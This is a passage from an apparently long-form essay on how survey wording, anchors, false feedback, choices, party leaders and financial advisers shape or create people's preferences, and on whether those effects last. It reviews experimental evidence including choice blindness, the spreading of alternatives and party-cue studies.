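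Random slips alone can't explain that imbalance, because they should have occurred in both directions at similar rates. A better explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar prizes, so the $16 gets more weight than it does in a choice. Franklin and colleagues observe more generally that people judge an object differently when they compare it with alternatives than when they consider it by itself.

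In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tried to find out whether the choice or the stated price was at fault. They asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money, as well as between the bets. If someone says the long shot is worth $5 but takes $4 over the long shot, the stated price is too high, judged by that person's own choices. Overpricing of long shots accounted for about two-thirds of the reversals by itself.

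This explains much about where reversals come from, but it assumes that the choices are correct and measures the prices against them. Someone who trusted prices could say that the choices undervalued the long shot. We would need some other reason to think that choices show what people want better than prices do.

### Constructed preferences

Slovic, along with John Payne and other psychologists, concluded that people often construct their preferences. They have some general values, some beliefs about the options and several ways of reaching a decision, such as weighing all the pros and cons or going by the most important feature. The task affects which values they think of and which method they use, so a different task can lead the same person to a different preference.

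Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated the disagreement with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, and the second says he calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." According to the theory of constructed preferences, asking people what they want often creates the preference, just as the third umpire's call makes a pitch a ball or a strike.

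The theory allows for people already having some preferences. Someone who has eaten hundreds of apples and hates them doesn't need to construct a preference when offered another. Construction should matter most when options are unfamiliar, when the person has conflicting reasons for choosing between them, or when the answer has to be in an awkward form such as a price.

The rival view is that people have real preferences and the framing of a question adds error to their answers. A person might have a fairly definite attitude to communist reporters, and the order of the questions might push their answer up or down. Plott later proposed that people discover their preferences through practice, good incentives and feedback, so the mistakes in their early answers fade with experience. Some evidence supports this. Preference reversals became much less common when experimenters had people price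 bets in repeated markets.

The surveys also contain some evidence of real attitudes. Question order changed the answers about business spending on elections, but it barely affected which countries were more permissive. The correlation between countries' approval rates when that question came first and when it came second was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These are country averages, though, and they could correlate this strongly even if many people in each country had no settled view.

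Both theories predict that people near the middle will be the easiest to move. A small error can push someone with a weak preference to the other side, and someone with no preference has nothing to keep their answer stable. So showing that answers shift isn't enough to tell the theories apart.

Smith describes a model by the psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski in which people interpret the question, recall relevant thoughts, form a judgment and pick a response. An earlier question can interfere at any of these steps. If it changes how people interpret the next question, they may be expressing the same preference about a different thing. If it changes what they recall, they may base their judgment on different but equally genuine beliefs. If they form a judgment but alter their response to seem consistent, they have a preference that their answer doesn't show.

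So each theory may be right about some people and some questions. Many Americans in 1948 presumably disliked communism and believed in fair treatment long before any interviewer arrived. But many of them probably had no view about which attitude should prevail when communist reporters wanted to come to America, and they formed one during the interview, at least for the moment. Better measurement could have revealed their existing attitudes but not a decision they hadn't yet made.

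### Information and reasons

Some psychologists and philosophers defend people who respond to frames. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still tell the listener different things, because speakers don't choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it was full before. Similarly, a doctor who says that an operation has a 90 percent survival rate may be hinting that she recommends it, and a patient who takes the hint isn't being irrational.

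This could explain part of the disease problem. A person who reads that a programme will save 200 people may take the wording as a sign that the programme is good. The wording also doesn't mention the other 400. The psychologist David Mandel found that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain programme better than one that saves exactly 200. When he changed the wording to say exactly how many would live or die, the framing effect disappeared.

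The argument from information also fits a 1941 experiment in which Donald Rugg asked Americans about public speeches against democracy. Klein and colleagues report that 62 percent said the country should not allow such speeches, but only 46 percent said it should forbid them. Not allowing something is logically the same as forbidding it, but "forbid" may suggest a new law and a harsher punishment, so people could reasonably answer the two questions differently.

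Sometimes a question gives information outright. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, imagines an interviewer asking, "Did you know that 50,000 Americans die each year because of drunk drivers?" and then asking about tougher penalties. He says it is hard to know whether such a question creates an attitude or reminds people of one they already had.

Information doesn't explain preference reversals so easily, because both tasks show people every prize and its probability, and asking for a price doesn't seem to hint that the long shot is better. Information also doesn't explain much of the reporters experiment, because an interviewer who asks about American reporters first tells people nothing about communist ones.

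The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has a defence that suits the reporters better. He argues that different frames can bring out different real reasons, and that someone can rationally prefer an action under one description and not under another. In Greek legend, King Agamemnon can get his fleet a fair wind only by sacrificing his daughter Iphigenia. He can see this as following the will of a goddess and leading his army, or as murdering his child. He knows that both describe the same act, and he has reasons to care about both. Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon would reason worse if he ignored either description.

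Fairness is likewise a good reason to admit communist reporters if one expects Russia to admit Americans. A later survey seems to have worked similarly. The Journalist's Resource describes the political psychologist David Wilson's analysis of a 2014 survey of 900 American adults. Eighty-six percent agreed that it is sometimes acceptable for a parent to spank a child, but only 70 percent agreed among those who had just answered a question about a man hitting a woman. Wilson thinks the earlier question made people notice the similarity between the two. Many would consider that similarity relevant, and those who had not thought of it may have been glad to have it pointed out.

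These defences make the people in the experiments look more sensible, but they don't establish which answer to use. A parent who notices a similarity between spanking and domestic violence might also notice important differences if another question brought those up. And the more reasonable it is to take a hint from someone's wording, the more easily that person can influence the answer by choosing words that favour one option.

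### Who resists framing?

People with firm opinions seem harder to move, though the evidence is mixed. Smith looked at a survey that asked people whether they agreed with six gloomy statements, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, and how much confidence they had in major companies. Some people were asked about the statements first, and others about the companies first. Among people who agreed with three of the statements, 33 percent said they had a great deal of confidence in companies when asked about them first, but only 10 percent did when asked after the statements. Among those who agreed with all six, the share fell only from 12 to 6 percent. Among those who agreed with none, it rose from 40 to 52 percent, perhaps because rejecting each statement reminded them that they were fairly content.

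Smith suspected that many people in the middle had no fixed attitude and had answered more or less at random. But he found that the middle group was no less educated than the rest and no more likely to answer "don't know" to other questions, so some of them may have had moderate but definite opinions. The groups were also small, with 40 to 110 people in each. Still, Smith's explanation fits what the pollster Scott Keeter says about elections. Most people know whom they will vote for, but undecided voters are more likely to be affected by earlier questions.

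Some people answer more consistently than others when they see both frames. In 2003, Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir gave people several framing problems, including the disease problem. Those who said they enjoyed hard thinking were about as affected as anyone else by the first version they saw, but they were more likely than others to give a matching answer when they later saw the other version. The answer they stick to may still depend on which version came first.

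In an experiment published in 2001, the political scientist James Druckman labelled the two programmes in the disease problem as the Democrats' and the Republicans'. Many participants then chose their own party's programme, and the wording of the problem had much less effect. In his larger study, published in 2004, framing effects also shrank, and often disappeared, when people read the opposite frame as well or discussed the problem with people who had read it. Discussion reduced the effects less when everyone had read the same frame.

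Outside the laboratory, people often hear from both sides, so experiments that show each person only one frame may exaggerate how easily wording sways them. But people can resist a frame without having a preference of their own. A Democrat who picks the Democrats' programme under either wording has resisted the frame, yet would presumably have picked the other programme if the party labels had been swapped.

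## When does a question or a first choice leave a lasting preference?

In a 1948 experiment, asking about American reporters first made many people more willing to admit communist reporters, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they were still willing a month later. To find out whether a question has a lasting effect on preferences, researchers need to compare the people they influenced with people they didn't, and then measure both groups again after a delay. Many well-known experiments compared the two groups but didn't measure them again later.

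### Starting from an arbitrary price

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay for each. A random device decided which answer counted, so students could have to buy something.

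Students with numbers above the median offered 57 to 107 percent more than the others, depending on the product. On average, the fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Psychologists call a number that pulls later estimates towards it an anchor.

Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. They apparently knew which products they preferred but not how much each was worth to them.

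Ariely and his coauthors suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so she could reasonably accept or refuse either wine at that price. If she accepts the ordinary wine at $25, she has decided it is worth at least that much, so the better wine must be worth more. Her later prices will all be consistent with each other, even though they depend on an answer that could easily have been no.

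Consistent choices are therefore weak evidence that a preference existed beforehand. Someone who remembered every past choice and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if a coin toss had decided the first choice. In the lottery experiments, the wish to be consistent helped people correct what they saw as mistakes, but it can also lead people to stick with a choice they first made by chance.

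The other experiments tested how long the first number's effect lasts. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 132 people listened to an unpleasant high-pitched noise through headphones. Some then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over the next nine rounds, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing 10, 30 or 60 seconds of it. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between them did not close over the rounds.

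In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each with its own suggested payment. The suggestions rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for half the students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the rest. By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three numbers, but the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and the group that started at 90 asked for 63. The first number mattered more than the latest one, even though it had come with a different noise.

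Trading with other people didn't remove the effect of the starting amount either. When 53 students bid against each other in small groups for the chance to earn money by listening, the bids within each group converged. But groups that started from $1 kept bidding well above groups that started from 10 cents.

The effect is narrower than it looks, though, because the anchor seems to have changed the price students put on the noise without changing how much they disliked it. In a version with 90 students and longer noises, those with high social security numbers wanted $5.76 on average to listen, compared with $3.55 for those with low numbers. But the two groups ranked the noise about equally against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The effect doesn't depend on money, since an anchor in minutes also changed how much of the noise people would endure to avoid a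 nasty drink, but that was still a trade-off between two particular things.

All of these effects appeared within a single session, and the noise experiments with 10-to-60-second sounds took about 25 minutes. The effects show that an arbitrary starting point can still influence people after the question that introduced it, but they don't show that the influence lasts a week.

Later research also makes the original effects look unusually large. Maniadis and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring in economics*, pooled 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than those first reported. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, report that many studies have reproduced anchoring of factual estimates, but that results for prices have been inconsistent. *Anchors as Semantic Primes in Value Construction* describes the few studies of unpleasant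 experiences, such as the noise, as inconsistent too.

Researchers also disagree about whether anchors affect prices when real money is at stake. A 2022 experiment, *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, found what its title states. But paying participants made no discernible difference across the 53 pooled studies, and Ariely's students were facing real purchases. Anchors probably do move the prices people will pay to some extent, but even a bigger effect within one session wouldn't show whether the change lasts.

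### Descriptions that resist correction

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a treatment fails in 30 cases out of 100, and later adds that it works in 70. If the first description had no lasting effect, the patient would now feel the same about the treatment as if she had heard only the second.

Early studies of politics found roughly this. According to Ledgerwood and Boydstun (2017), people in those studies tended to respond to whichever frame was in front of them, unless they had heard the first one repeatedly. But those studies mostly used messages that stressed different aspects of an issue. Ledgerwood and Boydstun instead described the same thing in both positive and negative terms, and varied the order. People's attitudes changed less when the description switched from negative to positive than when it switched from positive to negative. So hearing about the successes after the failures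 would probably reassure this patient less than hearing about the failures after the successes would worry another patient.

*When Good Is Stickier Than Bad* looks at both possible gains and possible losses, and finds that a positive description can be harder to dislodge than a negative one when people stand to gain something. The effect of a negative description seems to be tied to the particular object described. In two experiments in *Sticky Frames and What's in a Name*, renaming the object did not remove the effect, but switching to a different object weakened it.

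So a first frame can still affect someone after she hears a second one. That doesn't show the effect would last a week with no frame at all, and the patient's remaining wariness need not be a new preference. She may just remember the 30 failures, which are still real after someone has mentioned the 70 successes.

### Asking people what they intend to do

Research on behaviour gives better evidence about what happens after a delay. Researchers ask some people whether they intend to exercise, give blood or attend a screening, ask others nothing, and later compare what the two groups do. If the people who were asked are more likely to do the activity, the difference is called the question-behaviour effect.

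*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking such questions changed behaviour by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, that would move an average person to about the 59th percentile of people who were not asked. The effect was larger for easy and socially approved behaviour, and among students.

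A later review of health behaviour, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found much less. The effect was 0.14 among students but only 0.05 among everyone else, which would move an average person to about the 52nd percentile. The results varied by behaviour:

| Behaviour | People in the studies | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Flossing | 157 | 0.50 |
| Physical activity | 1,171 | 0.21 |
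| Blood donation | 14,094 | 0.05 |
| Screening | 56,544 | 0.04 |
| Drinking | 7,806 | 0.03 |

The largest effect comes from the smallest group, which is a reason to doubt it. The data for blood donation, screening and drinking are also compatible with no effect.

Individual studies have found changes that lasted. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites one in which students asked about their intentions to exercise reported 12 percent more exercise two months later. In another, asking about drinking reduced it by 18 percent a year later. But the pooled effect on drinking is close to zero, so it would be unwise to rely on the second result. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compared two reviews that reached different conclusions and judged that the case for using such questions in public health was "currently limited".

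Even a lasting change in behaviour might not involve a change in preference. If a doctor asks Ted whether he intends to smoke less, and he then smokes less for two months, the question may have reminded him of a wish he already had. The effect is larger for approved behaviour, which fits this explanation. But Wood and her coauthors found little support for the idea that questions work by making existing attitudes easier to call to mind, or for the other explanations they examined, so we don't know why questions sometimes have this effect.

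### A false record of one's own answer

Experimenters can also make people believe they gave an answer they never gave. In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes handed them the other photograph as if they had chosen it. Many didn't notice, and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* recounts that people have done the same after tasting jams and picking a favourite, when experimenters secretly switched the jams before asking for reasons. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

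In 2014, Johansson's group reported that people who had accepted an option they hadn't picked as their own choice later rated it more highly and were more likely to choose it. But the effect may not last, since Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), who also used faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a change in preference soon afterwards but none a week later.

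In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether political opinions are firmer. They ran two experiments in Sweden, with 140 and 232 participants. On a tablet, people marked how far they agreed with 12 statements about current issues, such as whether the state should take schools back from local government. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the other side of the scale, so that agreement became disagreement or the reverse. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong.

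Participants corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. A few minutes later they filled in a paper questionnaire containing the same statements. In the first experiment, their opinions had switched sides on 73 percent of the statements for which they had accepted a false answer, and in the second, on 67 percent. About a week later, the figures were 41 and 47 percent.

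Those figures overstate the effect, because participants decided which false answers to accept. They were more likely to correct answers they had felt sure about, so the accepted ones include more weak opinions, which can easily cross the middle of the scale even when the answers haven't been altered. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones, because the tablet selected at random which to alter. The percentages below for all altered answers are calculated from the published figures.

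| Answers on the opposite side after a week (%) | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 41 | 47 |
| Altered and corrected | 10 | 8 |
| All altered answers | 26 | 27 |
| Unaltered answers | 12 | 17 |

By this measure, the false record had moved between a tenth and a seventh of the altered opinions to the other side a week later. The average shift caused by altering an answer shrank over that week, from about 13 points to 5 on the 100-point scale in the first experiment and from about 12 to 7 in the second.

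Half the participants also had to explain their answers. When participants accepted a false answer, their initial shift was about 10 points larger if they had explained it. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people talk themselves into the new position. That is plausible, but participants who had to explain their answers also corrected slightly more of the false ones, so those who still accepted them may have been unusually easy to move. Across all the altered answers, asking for reasons made no clear difference. People who talked longer about an accepted answer did not shift more either.

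Votes may be harder to change than single opinions. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' survey answers to place them in the opposing political camp. Participants detected at most 22 percent of the alterations, and some had shifted when the researchers immediately asked again how they would vote. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident in the false answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. False feedback made American voters see themselves as more open to both candidates, but *Depolarizing American voters* claims only that this happened "at least momentarily".

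*Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* reports the longest-lasting effect of this general kind. Experimenters falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it and still behaved differently towards the food up to four months later. Their new preference, like that of the shopper who gives up fluoride toothpaste after changing her mind about what it does, rests on a belief that someone could correct.

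The altered political opinions rest on a false belief too, about what the person had said. Strandberg's team revealed the trick only after the last questionnaire, so the experiments don't show whether people would keep their new opinions after learning of it. Someone who keeps an opinion after learning where it came from can more fairly call it their own than someone who would drop it at once.

### Does choosing something make us like it more?

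In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced an experiment in which people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. The usual explanation is that people feel uneasy about the good points of what they rejected and the bad points of what they chose, and that they relieve this unease, known as cognitive dissonance, by changing what they like.

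Chen and Risen proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this experiment would find spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Their proof assumes only that ratings and choices each partly reflect preferences, and that ratings contain some error.

For example, suppose 80 people all rate poster A one point above poster B. In fact, 60 of them prefer A by two points, and the other 20 prefer B by two points but rated the posters carelessly. The errors cancel out, because A's true average lead is (60 × 2 − 20 × 2) / 80 = 1, the same as in the ratings. Everyone then chooses the poster they really prefer and rates both again, this time accurately.

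| | A's lead, first rating | A's lead, second rating | How much the chosen poster gained on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people who choose A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 people who choose B | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| All 80 people | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The chosen poster has gained 1.5 points on average, although nobody has changed their mind. The researchers learned from each person's choice which poster that person really preferred, and they used that information to decide which changes to count as gains.

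The general argument follows the same steps. Let *d* be A's lead on the first rating. If preferences are stable, A's average lead on the second rating is also *d*. That average combines the people who choose A, whose average lead for A is *a*, with those who choose B, whose average lead for A is *b*. Because choices partly reflect preferences, *a* is larger than *b*, so *d* must lie between them:

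*a* > *d* > *b*

The chosen poster gains *a* − *d* in the first group and *d* − *b* in the second. Both are positive, so there is always some spreading.

Leaving out the people who choose B doesn't solve the problem. Researchers often did this and compared the remaining people with a control group who rated the posters twice without choosing. In the example, the remaining 60 show a gain of 1 for poster A, while a control group like the original 80 would show no change because it still includes the people who secretly prefer B.

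Chen and Risen found a similar mistake in an experiment with four-year-olds and monkeys. Suppose a child seems to like an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, and picks the apple over the banana. The child then chooses between the banana and the cherry. If choosing had no effect, one might expect the banana to win half the time. However, only three strict rankings fit the first choice:

- apple, banana, cherry
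- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The cherry beats the banana in two of the three rankings. If all three are equally likely, children with stable preferences will pick the banana only a third of the time. The experiment used stickers instead of fruit, and the children picked the equivalent of the banana 37 percent of the time. The researchers had taken this result as evidence that rejecting something makes a child like it less.

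To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose afterwards. The second group chose too late to affect their rankings, but the print they chose still gained 1.75 places on the other. In the group that chose before the second ranking, the gain was 2.20 places, and the difference between the groups was not reliable.

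In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The spreading was 0.94 places in the group where choice couldn't have caused it and 1.94 places in the other group. So about half of the spreading in the other group may have been a real effect of choosing, though the difference between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

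### The corrected experiments

The proof shows that Brehm's design can't establish the effect, but the effect may still be real. One way around the problem is to make sure that existing preferences can't guide the choice. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations but had no way to tell the options apart. Their ratings still changed afterwards.

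*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that had corrected for the problem in various ways. Across 2,191 participants, the average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, with no sign that researchers had left negative results unpublished. An earlier paper, *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013), found an average of 0.26. The effect therefore seems real but modest.

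The effect may not extend to choices about money. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) offered people a lottery alongside another that was plainly worse or plainly better. Almost everyone took the better one, so the experimenters could randomly assign people to choose or reject a given lottery without deceiving them. Participants then chose between that lottery and a new one that wasn't clearly better or worse. They did this for eight pairs of lotteries, with real payments.

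Among the 586 people who always took the better option in the first stage, those who had chosen the lotteries earlier later picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. The researchers planned the test in advance with enough people to detect a small effect, so this is good evidence that merely having taken a lottery doesn't make people want it more.

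It doesn't contradict the pooled result, because the first choices were too easy. People don't have to talk themselves into taking a lottery that obviously pays more. In Brehm's design, people choose between two things they like about equally and have to give one up.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. Lee and Holyoak (2023) note that researchers have commonly seen spreading as a way of reducing dissonance. Another possibility is that people refine their opinions of two similar options while comparing them, before they choose. Didyk (2025), in *Cognitive Processes in Choice-Induced Preference Change*, compares dissonance with hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was obvious all along.

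Evidence for dissonance from a related experiment has also weakened. In that design, people write an essay against their own opinion, and dissonance theory predicts that those who feel they did so freely will move towards the essay's position. Chen and Risen's criticism doesn't apply here, because everyone agrees to write the essay. But Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) reported a joint replication by many laboratories in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, and the results cast doubt on whether the design provides robust evidence for dissonance.

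Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, asked people to rate holiday destinations before choosing between them, immediately afterwards, and again two and a half to three years later. The final ratings still showed the effect of the choices. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reports long-term effects of choosing on how much people like certain smells. The holiday choices were hypothetical, so nobody had visited a destination because of the experiment and enjoyed it. In ordinary life, people often live with what they chose for years, and that experience could strengthen or reverse the preference.

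### Which effects last, and for which preferences?

| Influence | Longest delay | What remained | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between similar holiday destinations | Up to 3 years | A change in liking | Lasting |
| False record of a political answer | 1 week | Roughly half the initial shift | Fading, but partly lasting |
| False record of choosing a face | 1 week | No detectable change | Fading |
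| Arbitrary first price for a noise | About 25 minutes | The whole gap | Doubtful beyond one session |
| Negative description | Until a second description | A weaker response to the positive one | Doubtful over time |
| Question about intentions | Up to a year | A small change in behaviour at most | Doubtful as a change in preference |

The lasting effects were mostly on preferences that were initially weak or nearly balanced, and none of these experiments made anyone love something they had hated. The holiday destinations were about equally attractive, and the Swedish participants usually corrected a false answer when they held their real opinion strongly and confidently.

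Questions and first choices probably influence preferences most when the options are unfamiliar, since most researchers think that preferences settle with experience, as Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) note in *Constructing Stable Preferences*. But experience doesn't always remove the effect of an arbitrary starting price. In the noise experiment, a gap remained between people who had started from 10 cents and those who had started from 50, even after nine rounds of pricing the same sound.

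So a single question is unlikely to have a lasting effect on Ted's craving, since he has smoked for years and knows what he enjoys about it. A choice between two clinics he has never heard of is easier to influence. If he picks one because of how a leaflet describes it, he may come to prefer it and still prefer it next year. By then his preference would be definite and stable, and an interviewer meeting him for the first time couldn't tell that it began with the leaflet.

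## How far do human advisers and leaders shape what people want?

An adviser is any person or system, including an AI system, whose recommendation or argument someone takes into account when choosing. Suppose Ted's doctor recommends one of two clinics he has never heard of, and he goes there. He may only want whichever clinic she thinks is best, in which case he would happily switch if she later recommended the other. Or her advice may have led him to prefer this clinic in particular, so that he would argue with her if she changed her mind.

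He turns up at the same clinic in both cases, so to tell them apart an investigator could ask him again some time after the advice, explain how it influenced him and let him reconsider, or see how he responds when the adviser changes position. Researchers have tried versions of all three in politics and medicine.

### Letters from legislators

Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, worked with eight Democratic legislators from a Midwestern US state. Callers first asked voters for their views on four issues, such as the minimum wage or decriminalising marijuana. The legislators then wrote to some of these voters on official paper, taking positions that the voter had opposed or had no opinion about. A week after the letters arrived, callers rang the voters again for a seemingly unrelated survey.

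In the first experiment, with one legislator, 395 voters answered the second survey. Those he had written to were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him than those he hadn't. The effect is small, but many people probably never read the letter. Just over half of those he wrote to remembered getting something from him that year, compared with 20 percent of the others. If the letter influenced only the extra 30 percent or so who noticed it, it persuaded about one in five of them (6.5 / 30 ≈ 0.22). This estimate is rough, because a letter can influence someone who later forgets it.

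The other seven legislators tested whether reasons made a difference. Some voters got a letter with no political positions, some got a bare statement of a position, and some got the same position with a long argument for it. On a scale where 0 is disagreement, 0.5 is undecided and 1 is agreement, the bare statement moved opinions by 0.039 and the long argument by 0.022. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the arguments clearly didn't add much. Voters who had disagreed with the legislator thought no worse of him or her afterwards.

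So a leader can change some people's opinions without much argument, but may do so by changing their beliefs and not their basic wants. A voter who wants old people to have enough to live on may know nothing about a proposed state pension plan. If her legislator supports it, she may reasonably infer that it would help. Her new opinion of the plan is then like the shopper's preference for fluoride toothpaste, and she would change her mind if she learned that the plan wouldn't work.

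### Leaders who change sides

When supporters agree with their leader, they may have chosen the leader because they already agreed. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, got around this problem by using real statements from Donald Trump, who had made both liberal and conservative statements on many issues. The people most likely to follow him, in either direction, were strong Republicans, those who approved of him, those who knew little about politics and those who called themselves conservatives.

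Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, got similar results with 978 people and 20 issues. This time, participants had been asked a few weeks earlier how much they cared about each issue. On a scale from −1 to 1, Republicans who didn't care at all about an issue moved 0.32 in the liberal direction when told Trump took the liberal side, and those who cared very much moved 0.22. When told he took the conservative side, those who didn't care at all moved 0.06 in the conservative direction, and those who cared very much moved 0.18. So caring about an issue seems to make people harder to move away from their party's usual position but easier to move towards it, though the margins of error overlap.

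Even the Republicans who cared most moved by about a tenth of the scale when Trump took the liberal side. But someone can care a lot about health care and have no opinion on a particular bill. The first survey didn't ask people for their opinions, so we can't tell how many gave up an opinion they already had and how many formed a new one.

Researchers can learn more about this by following the same people through a party's real change of position, but Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) point out that parties rarely change their position on major issues. For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, they surveyed the same Danes five times, around two occasions when a party suddenly reversed its position on welfare. Opinions changed immediately and substantially, sometimes against people's previous views. A party can therefore replace existing opinions as well as supply missing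 ones. However, a real reversal comes with speeches and news coverage, so some supporters may have found the party's reasons convincing.

Voters don't always follow their parties. *Do voters follow?* covers four surveys of Norwegians before, during and after their government's 2014 proposal to ban street begging. Parties had only a modest influence, and when a party changed its position, its voters did not automatically change theirs. In *Party over Pocketbook*, Slothuus and Bisgaard looked at people with a personal stake in a policy. The parties' positions moved these people's opinions at least as much as in earlier research, but didn't lead them to go against their own interests.

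The experiments may also underestimate parties' influence on opinion. Slothuus argues in *Assessing the Influence of Political Parties on Public Opinion* that many participants already know where the parties stand, so telling them again changes little.

### What remains after three days

Most experiments on party influence record people's opinions within minutes of telling them the party's position. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) asks whether such experiments change people's attitudes or only make a certain answer more likely at that moment.

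In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt (2021) asked 773 American adults about five policies, such as whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve. For some of the policies, chosen at random for each person, they also told participants where Trump and Barack Obama stood. This moved people about half a point towards their own side's leader on a seven-point scale, and about half of the effect remained three days later. The researchers had picked policies on which earlier work had found clear effects, so the effect might be smaller for the average policy.

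A randomly chosen group of participants gave no opinions in the first survey, so they had no earlier answers to remember or defend. The effect after three days was no weaker among them. It therefore didn't depend on people having committed to an answer.

But participants may have remembered where the leaders stood and sided with their own leader again. If so, only that memory and their habit of loyalty lasted. Researchers can test this by checking whether people keep an opinion after their leader drops it. The Danish voters who changed their minds along with their party did not. Some of them may never have had a settled preference about the welfare policy itself, only one for siding with their party.

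### Advisers and portfolios

Financial advisers seem to have much more influence over what people do. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues studied advised Canadian households in *Retail Financial Advice* (2014). Their data cover more than 5,920 advisers and their 581,044 clients from 1999 to 2012, according to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, also titled *Retail Financial Advice* (2017).

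Financial advisers got their clients to take more risk and put them into similar portfolios whatever their risk preferences or stage of life. An adviser's own portfolio predicted the clients' portfolios well. In the version of the study published in 2017, the identity of a client's adviser explained considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk than a broad set of facts about the client, including age, risk tolerance and financial knowledge.

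Clients' choice of adviser is unlikely to explain all of this pattern. Bold investors might choose bold advisers, which would produce some of it even if advisers had no influence, but the adviser still mattered when the researchers controlled for everything about a client that stays the same over time.

A portfolio still doesn't show what its owner wants. In a standard textbook model, the share of their wealth that someone should put into stocks is

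expected extra return / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

The extra return is what stocks are expected to earn above a safe investment, and the variance measures how much their returns fluctuate. Suppose a client expects an extra return of 5 percent, the variance is 0.04 and his risk aversion is 2.5. He should then hold 0.05 / (2.5 × 0.04) = 50 percent in stocks. His adviser could get him to hold 70 percent in several ways:

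- She convinces him that the extra return will be 7 percent, since 0.07 / (2.5 × 0.04) = 0.7.
- She makes him more comfortable with risk, so that his risk aversion falls to about 1.8, since 0.05 / (1.8 × 0.04) is also about 0.7.
- He signs whatever she puts in front of him.

Only one of these explanations, a fall in the client's risk aversion, involves a change in how he feels about risk, and his portfolio can't show which explanation is right because it would be the same under each. The Canadian results give some reason to doubt that advisers usually changed their clients' risk aversion. If advisers had passed on their own taste for risk, clients of the same adviser should have reported similar risk preferences, but clients with different preferences held similar portfolios. However, if clients reported their preferences before they took the advice, the records wouldn't show a later change.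 It would help to know how clients invested after their adviser retired.

### Forms with a box already ticked

An advance directive is a document that states what care a patient wants if they become unable to decide for themselves. The choice is about as serious as any a person makes, so one might expect people to have firm preferences.

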